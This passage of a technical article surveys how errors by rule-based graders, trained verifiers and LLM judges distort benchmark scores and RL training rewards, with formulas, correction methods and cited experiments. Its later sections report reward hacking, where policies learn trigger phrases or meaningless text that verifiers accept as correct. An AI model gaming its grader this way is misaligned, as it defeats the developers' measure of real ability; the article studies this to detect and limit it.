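With short outputs, fine-tuning helped a great deal. The 8-billion-parameter xVerify was more accurate than a model four times its size that had not been fine-tuned for the task. But on difficult mathematics questions, xVerify accepted only 55.8% of correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92.0%. Developers often adopt a trained verifier to avoid such false negatives.

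Here, general-verifier accepted about a third of the wrong answers, although it had few false positives and was the best of the verifiers tested on the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. It was given long responses and a prompt written for another verifier, which may explain some of its errors. A trained verifier's accuracy can evidently depend on whether its input resembles its training data.

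Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers consistently lead in accuracy. But Qwen3-14B, a general model that reasons before giving a verdict, was slightly more accurate than every xVerify model when given the full response, and it had better recall than the 8-billion-parameter xVerify. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 did worse, both scoring below 85%.

The other VerifyBench, by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), has an ordinary set and a hard one. The ordinary set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people labelled each response. For the hard set, five general models graded about 1.45 million responses, and people labelled a sample of those on which the models split three to two. Only 291 of the 1,000 responses in the final hard set are correct, so a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%.

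The last two columns divide the hard set into its 430 multiple-choice responses and the other 570.

| Grader | Ordinary set | Hard set | Hard, multiple choice | Hard, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% | 68.4% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% | 92.6% | 84.4% |
| xVerify, 8 billion | 92.0% | 83.1% | 93.5% | 75.3% |
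| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 92.6% | 87.9% | 95.6% | 82.1% |

The trained verifiers had no advantage on the ordinary set. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, was as accurate as an xVerify model twice its size and almost as accurate as the largest CompassVerifier. GPT-4o did slightly better than both verifiers, although xVerify had outperformed it in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

The way the hard set was selected put some general models at a disadvantage, so its results may overstate the strong lead they seem to show for trained verifiers. The researchers chose responses on which five general models had split three to two. At most three of the five could be right on each response, so their average accuracy couldn't exceed 60%. Their published average was 60.6%, probably because their verdicts varied a little between runs. That figure mostly reflects how the responses were chosen. The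 trained verifiers took no part in the selection, so their scores are not comparable with those of the five.

GPT-4o was not involved either, and xVerify scored 10.5 points higher. Most of this lead came from multiple-choice questions, where xVerify was 18 points better, compared with about 5 points on the other questions. Math-Verify was more accurate than both on those other questions, though perhaps mostly from correctly rejecting wrong answers.

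The strongest general model in the table is gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It tied with the largest CompassVerifier on the hard set and beat it by 3 points on the ordinary one. Neither benchmark's published results include a general judge from 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 made very few errors on the solar-cell questions when given a reference answer, but no trained verifier was tested on them. These results therefore don't show how much accuracy, if any, a developer would now lose by choosing a small trained verifier over a frontier judge.

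## How grading errors change benchmark scores

A benchmark score is the share of responses that the grader accepts, whether or not they are correct. Let *p* be the share of responses that really are correct, *f* the grader's false-positive rate and *n* its false-negative rate. The grader accepts a share 1 − *n* of the correct responses and a share *f* of the incorrect ones, so on average:

reported score = *p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

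In the invented table in the first section, *p* was 60%, *f* was 5% and *n* was 20%. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50, which is the score that the table produced. The same formula can also take this form:

reported score = *f* + *p*(1 − *f* − *n*)

Statisticians call 1 − *f* − *n* *Youden's J*. It measures how much more often the grader accepts a correct response than an incorrect one. A perfect grader has a *J* of 1. If *J* is 0, every system gets the same expected score, *f*, however accurate it is.

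### Weak and strong systems

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge with an *f* of 30% and an *n* of 10%. The table applies the formula to four systems that this judge might grade.

| True accuracy | Reported score | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 75% | 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 84% | 12% |

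The score is exactly right for the system with a true accuracy of 75%, although 15% of the verdicts on it are wrong, because the false positives and false negatives cancel. They cancel when *p* = *f* / (*f* + *n*), where *p* is the system's true accuracy, *f* is the judge's false positive rate and *n* is its false negative rate. The judge overrates every system below that accuracy and underrates every system above it. For a rule-based grader with almost no false positives, that accuracy is near zero, so the grader underrates nearly every system.

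Grading errors multiply the differences between systems' scores by *J*, which is 0.6 here. The 60-point gap between the weakest and strongest systems becomes 36 points, and a 5-point improvement appears as 3. If *f* and *n* are the same for every system and *J* is positive, the expected scores stay in the correct order, but chance can more easily reverse the order of the measured scores because the gaps are smaller.

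### When rankings reverse

A grader's error rate often differs between systems, for example because one system boxes its answers and another writes sentences. Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong answer. System A is 70% accurate, but the grader rejects 15% of its correct answers because of their format. System B is 65% accurate, and the grader rejects only 3% of its correct answers. System A then scores 59.5% and System B about 63%, so the less accurate system ranks higher.

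A: 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5%

B: 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 63.1%

B now scores 3.6 points higher than A, although A's true accuracy is 5 points higher than B's. The order reverses when the grader rejects more than about 10% of A's correct answers.

When Hugging Face rescored its leaderboard with Math-Verify, the top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely. In the overall ranking, which also covered other subjects, the top four models kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

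In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a grading error in PHYBench, a set of physics problems. Its rule-based grader, which measures the edit distance between two formulas, gave no credit to P/(3√6) when the reference was √6P/18, although the two are equal. The researchers had physicists remove flawed questions, then retested the models with a language-model judge.

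| Model | Original grader, 100 questions | New judge, 87 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last to first, but the new ranking means little. Each model made four attempts at each question, and GPT-5.6-Sol finished one correct attempt ahead of Gemini. The choice of questions to review also favoured GPT-5.6-Sol, because the physicists looked for flaws only in questions it had failed in an earlier run.

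But removing questions explains little of the rise. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 13 removed questions every time, its original score on the other 87 would have been only 26.5 / 87 = 30.5%. The rest of the rise came from the new procedure, which used a different grader and a standard prompt to generate the responses. Under that procedure, the 20-point spread between the models nearly disappeared.

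### Correcting a score

Solving the formula for *p* gives a way to correct the reported score:

*p* = (reported score − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *n*)

For the invented table, the correction gives (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.60, which is the true accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Evaluators have to estimate *f* and *n* from an audit, in which people mark a sample of the responses. A confidence interval for the corrected score should therefore reflect the uncertainty of the audit as well as that of the benchmark. Without the small-sample adjustments that Lee, Zeng and colleagues add, the variance is:

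[*r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *n*(1 − *n*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *f* − *n*)²

Here *r* is the reported score, *N* is the number of responses in the benchmark, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses in the audit.

Suppose a system scores 50% on 2,000 questions, and the audit consists of the 200 responses in the invented table. The corrected score is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. Ignoring grading errors would give an interval of 48% to 52%. Even an unlimited number of questions would only narrow the margin of error from 6.9 points to 6.3, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating *n* on 120 correct responses.

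The evaluator could also ignore the grader and report the share of the 200 responses that people marked correct. If the audit is a random sample, the margin would be 6.8 points, slightly smaller than with the grader. A more accurate grader would be worth using, because with an *f* of 1% and an *n* of 5%, the same audit would give a margin of about 3.5 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the corrected score is more precise than human labels alone. If *f* and *n* are equal and the audit is large, the grader must be wrong on fewer than about 15% of responses, even for a system that scores 50%, where the grader helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. That task is harder than matching a reference, because the judge has to predict which of two responses a person preferred.

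### When the correction fails

The correction divides by *J*, so a *J* close to zero magnifies errors in the reported score. When *J* is 0.09, a one-point error in the reported score moves the corrected score by about 11 points.

The correction can also fail when an evaluator estimates *f* and *n* on one system and applies them to another. The corrected difference between the two systems is then the reported difference divided by *J*. If *J* is positive, dividing by it makes the difference larger but can't change its sign, so a reversed ranking stays reversed. For systems A and B, a shared *n* of 9% would give corrected scores of 65.4% and 69.3%, while using each system's own rates recovers the true scores of 70% and 65%.

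Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found both problems on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large judged the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without access to the reference answers or the models' final answer letters, so it made far more errors than a judge with a reference normally would. Its *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

| Estimate | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead in points (95% interval) |
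|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | 4.8 |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −17 to −8 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −49 to −19 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −64 to 53 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80.7% | 65.8% | 6 to 24 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with Qwen's rates made the mistake worse. Correcting with separate rates gave an interval too wide to be useful.

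*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the share of audited responses that people marked correct. It then adjusts this share based on the difference between the grader's acceptance rates on the benchmark and on the audit. The adjustment is smaller when the grader is less informative, so a poor grader doesn't make the estimate unstable. In this test, the method identified the right leader but overstated the lead.

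Prediction-powered inference needs human labels for every system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the audited responses are more or less accurate than the benchmark responses, as they might be if they came from an older model. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid in that case, provided *f* and *n* haven't changed.

Comparing the two systems' values of *J* is a useful check, but finding no clear difference isn't enough. On mathematics questions, Gemma and Qwen were almost tied, at 73.8% and 73.5%, and Fiedler found no statistically clear difference between their values of *J*. Correcting with Qwen's rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

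### Asking the same judge again

A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same response, so evaluators sometimes run it several times and take the majority verdict. This reduces random errors but not those the judge tends to repeat. If a judge correctly accepts 45° for π/4 in only 30% of attempts, a majority of nine verdicts is right only about 10% of the time.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strongly repeated verdicts depend on each other. They used 150 items from the ordinary set of VerifyBench, by Yan and colleagues, and 100 from its hard set. Seven open models graded each item ten times with each of three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer, for a total of 52,500 verdicts.

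Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, measured among items with the same true label. The formula used earlier for panels of judges then converts the number of repeated verdicts into an equivalent number of independent ones. On the ordinary set, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For Qwen3-8B with the standard prompt, ten verdicts were equivalent to 1.35 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.41.

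The correlation also undermines a method for estimating error rates without human labels. A *latent-class model* treats each item's true label as unknown and estimates the values of *p*, *f* and *n* that best explain how often the judge accepted each item. The standard version assumes that repeated verdicts on an item are independent given the item's true label, so if a judge makes the same mistake ten times, the model treats the agreement as evidence that the judge is right.

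The researchers tested this version on all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and set. It underestimated the sum of *f* and *n* every time, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% interval for *f* never contained the value calculated from human labels.

Zhang and Martinez propose a version in which each item has its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution. The model estimates ρ along with the other quantities and needs at least five verdicts per item. On the ordinary set, its intervals for *f* contained the human-based value in 19 of 21 combinations, but they were 53 points wide on average. On the hard set, the intervals contained the human-based value in only 12 of 21.

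The new version estimated *p* well only when the judge was good. The average error was 2.7 points when *J* was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when it was below 0.2. When *J* was positive, adding human labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error from 12.2 points to 2.7. The researchers chose the labelled items to have about the same share of correct responses as the whole set, so a random sample would reduce the error less.

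Different judges share errors, so nine can provide only about as much information as two independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. On one dataset, the nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

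In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same kind of task and still found only about two effective votes. People often disagree about these sentences, so the figures may not carry over to judges that compare answers with a reference.

### Wrong reference answers

If a grader made errors at the same rates as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the solar-cell questions when given a reference answer, a system with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 88%. For graders this accurate, wrong reference answers may be the larger problem, because they cause even a perfect equivalence test to give wrong grades.

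If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a system that is right 90% of the time on all questions scores about 81%, and one that is right 40% of the time scores about 36% (ignoring wrong answers that happen to match). The stronger system loses 9 points and the weaker one 4. Zhang points out that such errors cap scores in a way that looks the same as a limit on the models' ability. For one question in MMLongBench-Doc, the reference answer for the change in Amazon's return allowance was 60.3%, but the allowance fell from 156 to 62, so the right answer was −60.3%.

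An incomplete reference answer has a similar effect. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 624 answers that a judge compared with references. The judge wrongly rejected 66 answers, mostly where the references were incomplete, and wrongly accepted only 5.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions. They worked in two stages:

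1. Outside experts checked each question, reference answer and worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions without changes.
2. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections. Models suggested further repairs and checked the results, and internal experts again decided. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

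The researchers labelled the remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the benchmark, as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the question or the worked solution, so that total is not a count of wrong reference answers.

In one technique for generating text faster, a model accepts or rejects words proposed by a second model. One question was about the acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The reference answer was less than 1, but the theoretical rate is exactly 1.

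The researchers compared seven models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The table shows four of them. The last two columns cover only questions with a revised problem or reference answer.

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
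| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The overall order of the seven models didn't change, but some gaps between their scores did. Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 5.6 points to 3.5. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

Ansari and colleagues kept the grader the same while correcting CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. Experts repaired 29 questions or references and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. A better grader could not have produced that rise with the original questions and references.

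The way reviewers choose questions to check can bias the corrected score. On the physics questions in HLE, Ansari and colleagues again audited only those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The benchmark shrank from 202 questions to 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The original score equals about 95.5 correct answers. If all of these were among the 116 remaining questions, removing the other questions would by itself have raised the score to 82%. The removed questions may well have been flawed, but flawed questions that the model had passed stayed in. Checking a random sample would find both errors that lowered the score and errors that raised it.

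### What a benchmark report should state

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting judge-graded scores, and Zhang asks evaluators to name the judge with every score. Together with the problems above, their advice suggests that a report should state:

- the grader's exact version and settings, with its full prompt or rules, including the tolerance for rounding
- what the grader received (the question, the reference, and either the final answer or the whole response), and how the evaluator counted missing answers and failed verdicts
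- *f* and *n* for each system, with the number of responses that people marked and how the evaluator chose them
- whether the score is raw or corrected, by which method, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers
- how many reference answers someone checked, and how they selected them

A single figure for agreement with people can't replace *f* and *n*, because it doesn't show whether the errors raise or lower the score. If *J* is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

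For the invented grader, the numerical part of the statement could read: "The raw score was 50% on 2,000 questions. In a random audit of 200 responses, the grader accepted 4 of 80 incorrect answers and rejected 24 of 120 correct ones. The corrected score is 60%, with a 95% interval of 53–67% that includes uncertainty from the audit."

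## How grading errors act as training rewards

The usual way to train a policy on a grader's verdicts is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes several responses to the same question, and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Each response then gets an *advantage*, which measures how its reward compares with those of the rest of the group:

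advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the grader accepts a share *s* of the group's responses, each accepted response has an advantage of √((1 − *s*) / *s*), and each rejected one has −√(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a question and two of them are correct.

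| What the grader does | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| Rejects one correct response | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each |
| Rejects both correct responses | 0 each | 0 each |
| Accepts one incorrect response | +1.29 each | +1.29 for that one, −0.77 for the others |

A correct response that the grader rejects gets the same advantage as a wrong one, so training makes it less likely. If two of eight responses are correct and the grader rejects both, all eight rewards equal the mean, and the policy learns nothing from the question. A false positive has its largest effect when all eight responses are wrong, because the one the grader accepts gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

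Grading errors can also remove questions before training starts. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's team trained only on questions for which 2 to 5 of 8 responses were correct. If a question had two correct responses and the grader rejected one, this filter would drop the question as too hard.

Losing a whole group is more likely if a grader's mistakes on the same question tend to occur together. With a false-negative rate of 20% and independent errors, the grader would reject both correct responses 4% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based grader's failures within a group, although part of it may come from the difficulty of the questions. If the same correlation applied to the two correct responses, the grader would reject both about 12% of the time:

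0.2² + 0.53 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.12

### Random errors weaken the signal

An error is random if it depends on nothing except whether the response is correct. With random errors, a correct response earns 1 − *n* on average and an incorrect one earns *f*, where *n* and *f* are the false-negative and false-positive rates. Subtracting the group mean removes what all the responses have in common, so only the difference between these two averages affects learning:

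(1 − *n*) − *f* = 1 − *f* − *n*

This is Youden's *J*, which also determines how much grading errors shrink the gaps between benchmark scores. With the hypothetical grader's *f* of 5% and *n* of 20%, the learning signal is 75% as strong as with a perfect grader.

The result is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes with the number of accepted responses. A grader that makes no false positives and randomly rejects 20% of correct responses has a *J* of 0.80. In the group with two correct responses, this grader lowers the average advantage of a correct response from 1.73 to 1.47, a loss of 15% instead of 20%.

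If *J* is positive, random errors should slow learning without changing its direction. If *J* is 0, the policy should drift, and if *J* is negative, it should get worse. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues (2026) derived these outcomes mathematically and then observed them in code-generation experiments. The kind of error also mattered in those experiments. At a *J* of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

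### Errors the policy can trigger

*J* is a poor guide when an error depends on something the policy controls. Suppose a policy answers 40% of questions correctly, and its grader is perfect except that it accepts any response containing a certain phrase. At first the phrase appears in 1% of both correct and incorrect responses, so the false-positive rate is 1%, *J* is 0.99, and the grader looks excellent.

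But responses with the phrase always earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.4 on average. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, and the false-positive rate rises with it. Once every response contains the phrase, the grader accepts everything, *J* is 0, and the reward no longer favors correct answers. Random errors can't grow this way because no change in the policy's responses makes them more frequent.

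Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues (2026) built errors of this kind into a grader for arithmetic tasks. With one trigger for these errors, the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With another, accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the policy produced it before training. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it, because the extra reward was too small.

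Policies can also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. When a grader in these experiments rejected answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese. Policies trained with Math-Verify learn to put their answers in a box. Because of this adaptation, a strict grader can do less harm in training than one would expect from its error rate on other models' responses. However, the adaptation also produces the misleading gains from formatting that Lyu measured.

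### Gains from repairing false negatives

Xu and colleagues measured how often Prime Verifier, their rule-based grader, wrongly rejected responses during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, on 5,000 hard questions, with eight responses to each. Language models also regraded the responses, but their verdicts did not affect the training.

On average, about 20% of all responses were correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response in 50% of the groups, while the regrading found none in 35%. In the 15% of groups where only the regrading found a correct response, the policy had solved the question at least once but learned nothing from it.

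The researchers then compared training with Prime Verifier alone to training in which TinyV also graded the answers that Prime Verifier rejected. The table shows the percentage of questions each trained model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
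| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, the researchers' own set of 250 hard-to-grade questions. Without it, the average gains fall from 2.6 and 2.8 points to 0.2 and 1.6. Almost all of the 1.6-point gain comes from AMC, where the percentages imply a test of 83 questions and a difference of four correct answers.

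The final tests may understate the benefit of training with TinyV. Prime Verifier graded the other three benchmarks, so a model trained with TinyV got no credit there for correct answers in forms that Prime Verifier rejects. But the researchers chose training questions that had produced false negatives, and training on ordinary questions would probably produce a smaller gain.

Another comparison avoided the grading problem by using models trained on 5,000 questions with simple answers. These models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the models trained on hard-to-grade questions with the flawed rules. Models may also learn different things from the two sets of questions, but the result suggests that removing hard-to-grade questions from training lowers scores.

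Huang and colleagues found gains on more widely used benchmarks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from three datasets, grading answers with either Math-Verify alone or a hybrid of Math-Verify and a language model. One hybrid used general-verifier, and another used the small reasoning verifier that the researchers had fine-tuned. The scores for the first two datasets are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The last row shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

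| Training questions | Before training | Rules alone | Hybrid with general-verifier | Hybrid with the researchers' verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The best result on DeepScaleR, 57.3, came from a hybrid of rules and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model not trained as a verifier. The hybrid beat rules alone by 2.3 points, and this lead did not shrink with longer training. The extra grading increased training time by 25.7%. The gain was larger on WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify rejects more than half of correct answers, but the 3.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is only about 7 of its 198 questions.

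A gain of about two points in mathematics is larger than expected from *J* alone. On the stronger model's answers in the earlier test, adding general-verifier raised recall by about 0.06 and the false-positive rate by about 0.02, so *J* rose by 0.04. The larger gain is probably because the rules fail most often on hard questions. These have few correct responses, so a false negative is more likely to leave the group with none marked correct.

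Chen and colleagues added training experiments to the December 2025 version of their xVerify paper. The abstract gives an "18.4% improvement" for Qwen2.5-7B when xVerify supplies the rewards. That figure compares the model before and after training, so it includes the gains that reinforcement learning would produce with any reasonable grader. Gupta and Joshi put the gain over a model trained with Math-Verify at 0.8 points. That is small for a verifier that was about 10 points more accurate on mathematical answers, though a policy that learns to write what Math-Verify accepts would narrow the difference.

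A judge with low enough accuracy can still harm training. Gupta and Joshi report that in the training experiments accompanying Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### When policies exploit their graders

The fine-tuned reasoning verifier had better precision and recall than the DeepSeek model it came from, but it was a worse source of rewards on DeepScaleR (last column of the table above). To find out why, Huang and colleagues had the policy answer 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o to estimate the true reward.

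For about 450 steps, the hybrid's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's estimate. Then the hybrid's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's estimate fell, because the policy had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted as a correct answer. Math-Verify runs first and rejected this text, but the hybrid passes any answer Math-Verify rejects to the model, which accepted the text.

The score of 55.6 comes from this run's best checkpoint, before accuracy collapsed. The same divergence appeared after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified.

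The researchers then tested many verifiers directly, using 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 questions. Among the six kinds in their main results, the most effective one fooled their own verifier 35.0% of the time and general-verifier 28.5% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of the answers of any of these kinds. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. The most effective kind fooled Qwen2.5-72B only 1.3% of the time, but it fooled Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a math model of the same size, 37.8% of the time.

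These rates don't predict which verifier a policy will exploit. The policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier had found two kinds of deceptive answer, which fooled that verifier 29.5% and 10.6% of the time in the direct test. The untrained DeepSeek model accepted the same two kinds 23.6% and 20.8% of the time, but the policy trained with it never exploited them. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not capable enough to discover this weakness. Chance may also have contributed.

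When the hybrid used xVerify-3B as its model, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.4% when the hybrid used the untrained DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that give a verdict directly, because deceptive text can steer a written chain of reasoning and because training on a binary decision may teach a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

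This advice is plausible, but it rests on one successful run, which is limited evidence. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Li, Wu and Liu repeated the same training ten times on MATH, using a judge that returned a binary verdict. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit no answer, so a single run could easily have looked safe. The binary verdict did not reliably prevent collapse, so xVerify's robustness may come more from its training than from its short output.

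All these experiments used graders that are now old or small. Claude Opus 5.5 would probably be much harder to exploit, since the deceptive notes in Subramanian's test almost never misled it. But the phrase example shows that a grader with a very low initial error rate can still be exploited if the policy can reproduce the conditions that cause the error.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

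Two papers from 2026 have nearly opposite titles: *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang. Gupta and Joshi argue that most such conflicts disappear once the studies are sorted by type of error instead of error rate. The table shows some of the results they compare.

| Study | Type of error | Result |
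|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards flipped for 40% of questions | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Plesner and colleagues | All rewards flipped for up to 15% of groups | Best reward within 2 points of training without errors |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of individual rewards flipped | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Wrong references taken from the model's own mistakes | Loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong, 9.8 with all wrong |
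| Egashira and colleagues | False positives that the policy can trigger | Plateau or collapse |

Flipping all the rewards for a question reverses every advantage in its group. If this happens to 40% of questions, 60% of the groups push the policy in the right direction and 40% in the wrong one. The net effect is 20% of the normal signal, which equals *J* when *f* and *n* are both 0.4. Learning is slower but still in the right direction, and the policy trained by Lv and colleagues learned well. At 50%, *J* is 0, and their policy did not learn.

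Flipping individual rewards probably does more harm than flipping a whole group's rewards, because it creates a training signal where there should be none. If all eight responses are wrong, flipping every reward still leaves them equal, so the policy learns nothing. Flipping one gives a wrong response an advantage of +2.65. If each reward has a 10% chance of being flipped, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one flip (1 − 0.9⁸).

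The wrong references in Zhu and Kang are more harmful for a different reason. If the reference is a mistake that the model often makes, the grader rewards that mistake every time and rejects the right answer. The model can't spread this error to other questions by learning a phrase, so accuracy declines gradually instead of collapsing. A better equivalence test can't correct a wrong reference, and Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

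The training setup explains some of the remaining differences. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data and penalised the policy for moving away from its starting model, so a weaker signal may leave the policy less accurate than it would otherwise have been. They had also removed GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points.

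*J* also doesn't explain some results with Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a *J* of 0, so the model should have learned nothing about which answers were right. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same treatment.

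One possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions, and training only made it better at using what it remembered. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) supports this with evidence that Qwen2.5 could often complete a question from an older mathematics benchmark when given only the first part, while Llama 3 seldom could. Other researchers attribute the gains to how GRPO limits its updates or to the strength of the model, and the question remains open.

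This problem affects much of the evidence on graders. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. The TinyV experiments and those by Huang and colleagues also trained only Qwen2.5 models. Comparing two graders on the same model reduces the problem, because both runs start from a model that has memorised the same questions. But if almost any reward raises the score, it is harder to tell from the benchmark which grader is better.

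### Limiting the damage

If a grader's errors are random and their rates are known, developers can correct for them during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false-negative rate. It estimates this rate by sending about 10% of the answers that a rule-based grader rejects to a small verifier. With artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, it raised the score by only 1.2 to 2.8 points, and it failed when the reference answers were wrong. Nobody has tested it on errors that the model being trained can exploit.

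Developers can detect exploitation by regularly comparing the training reward with a more reliable grader's verdicts on the policy's latest responses, as Huang and colleagues did. Testing the grader once before training isn't enough because both the responses and the error rates change. In the example of the phrase, the initial test would have found a false-positive rate of 1%.

Using the more reliable grader for only some of the training steps has limited benefit. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct grader every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

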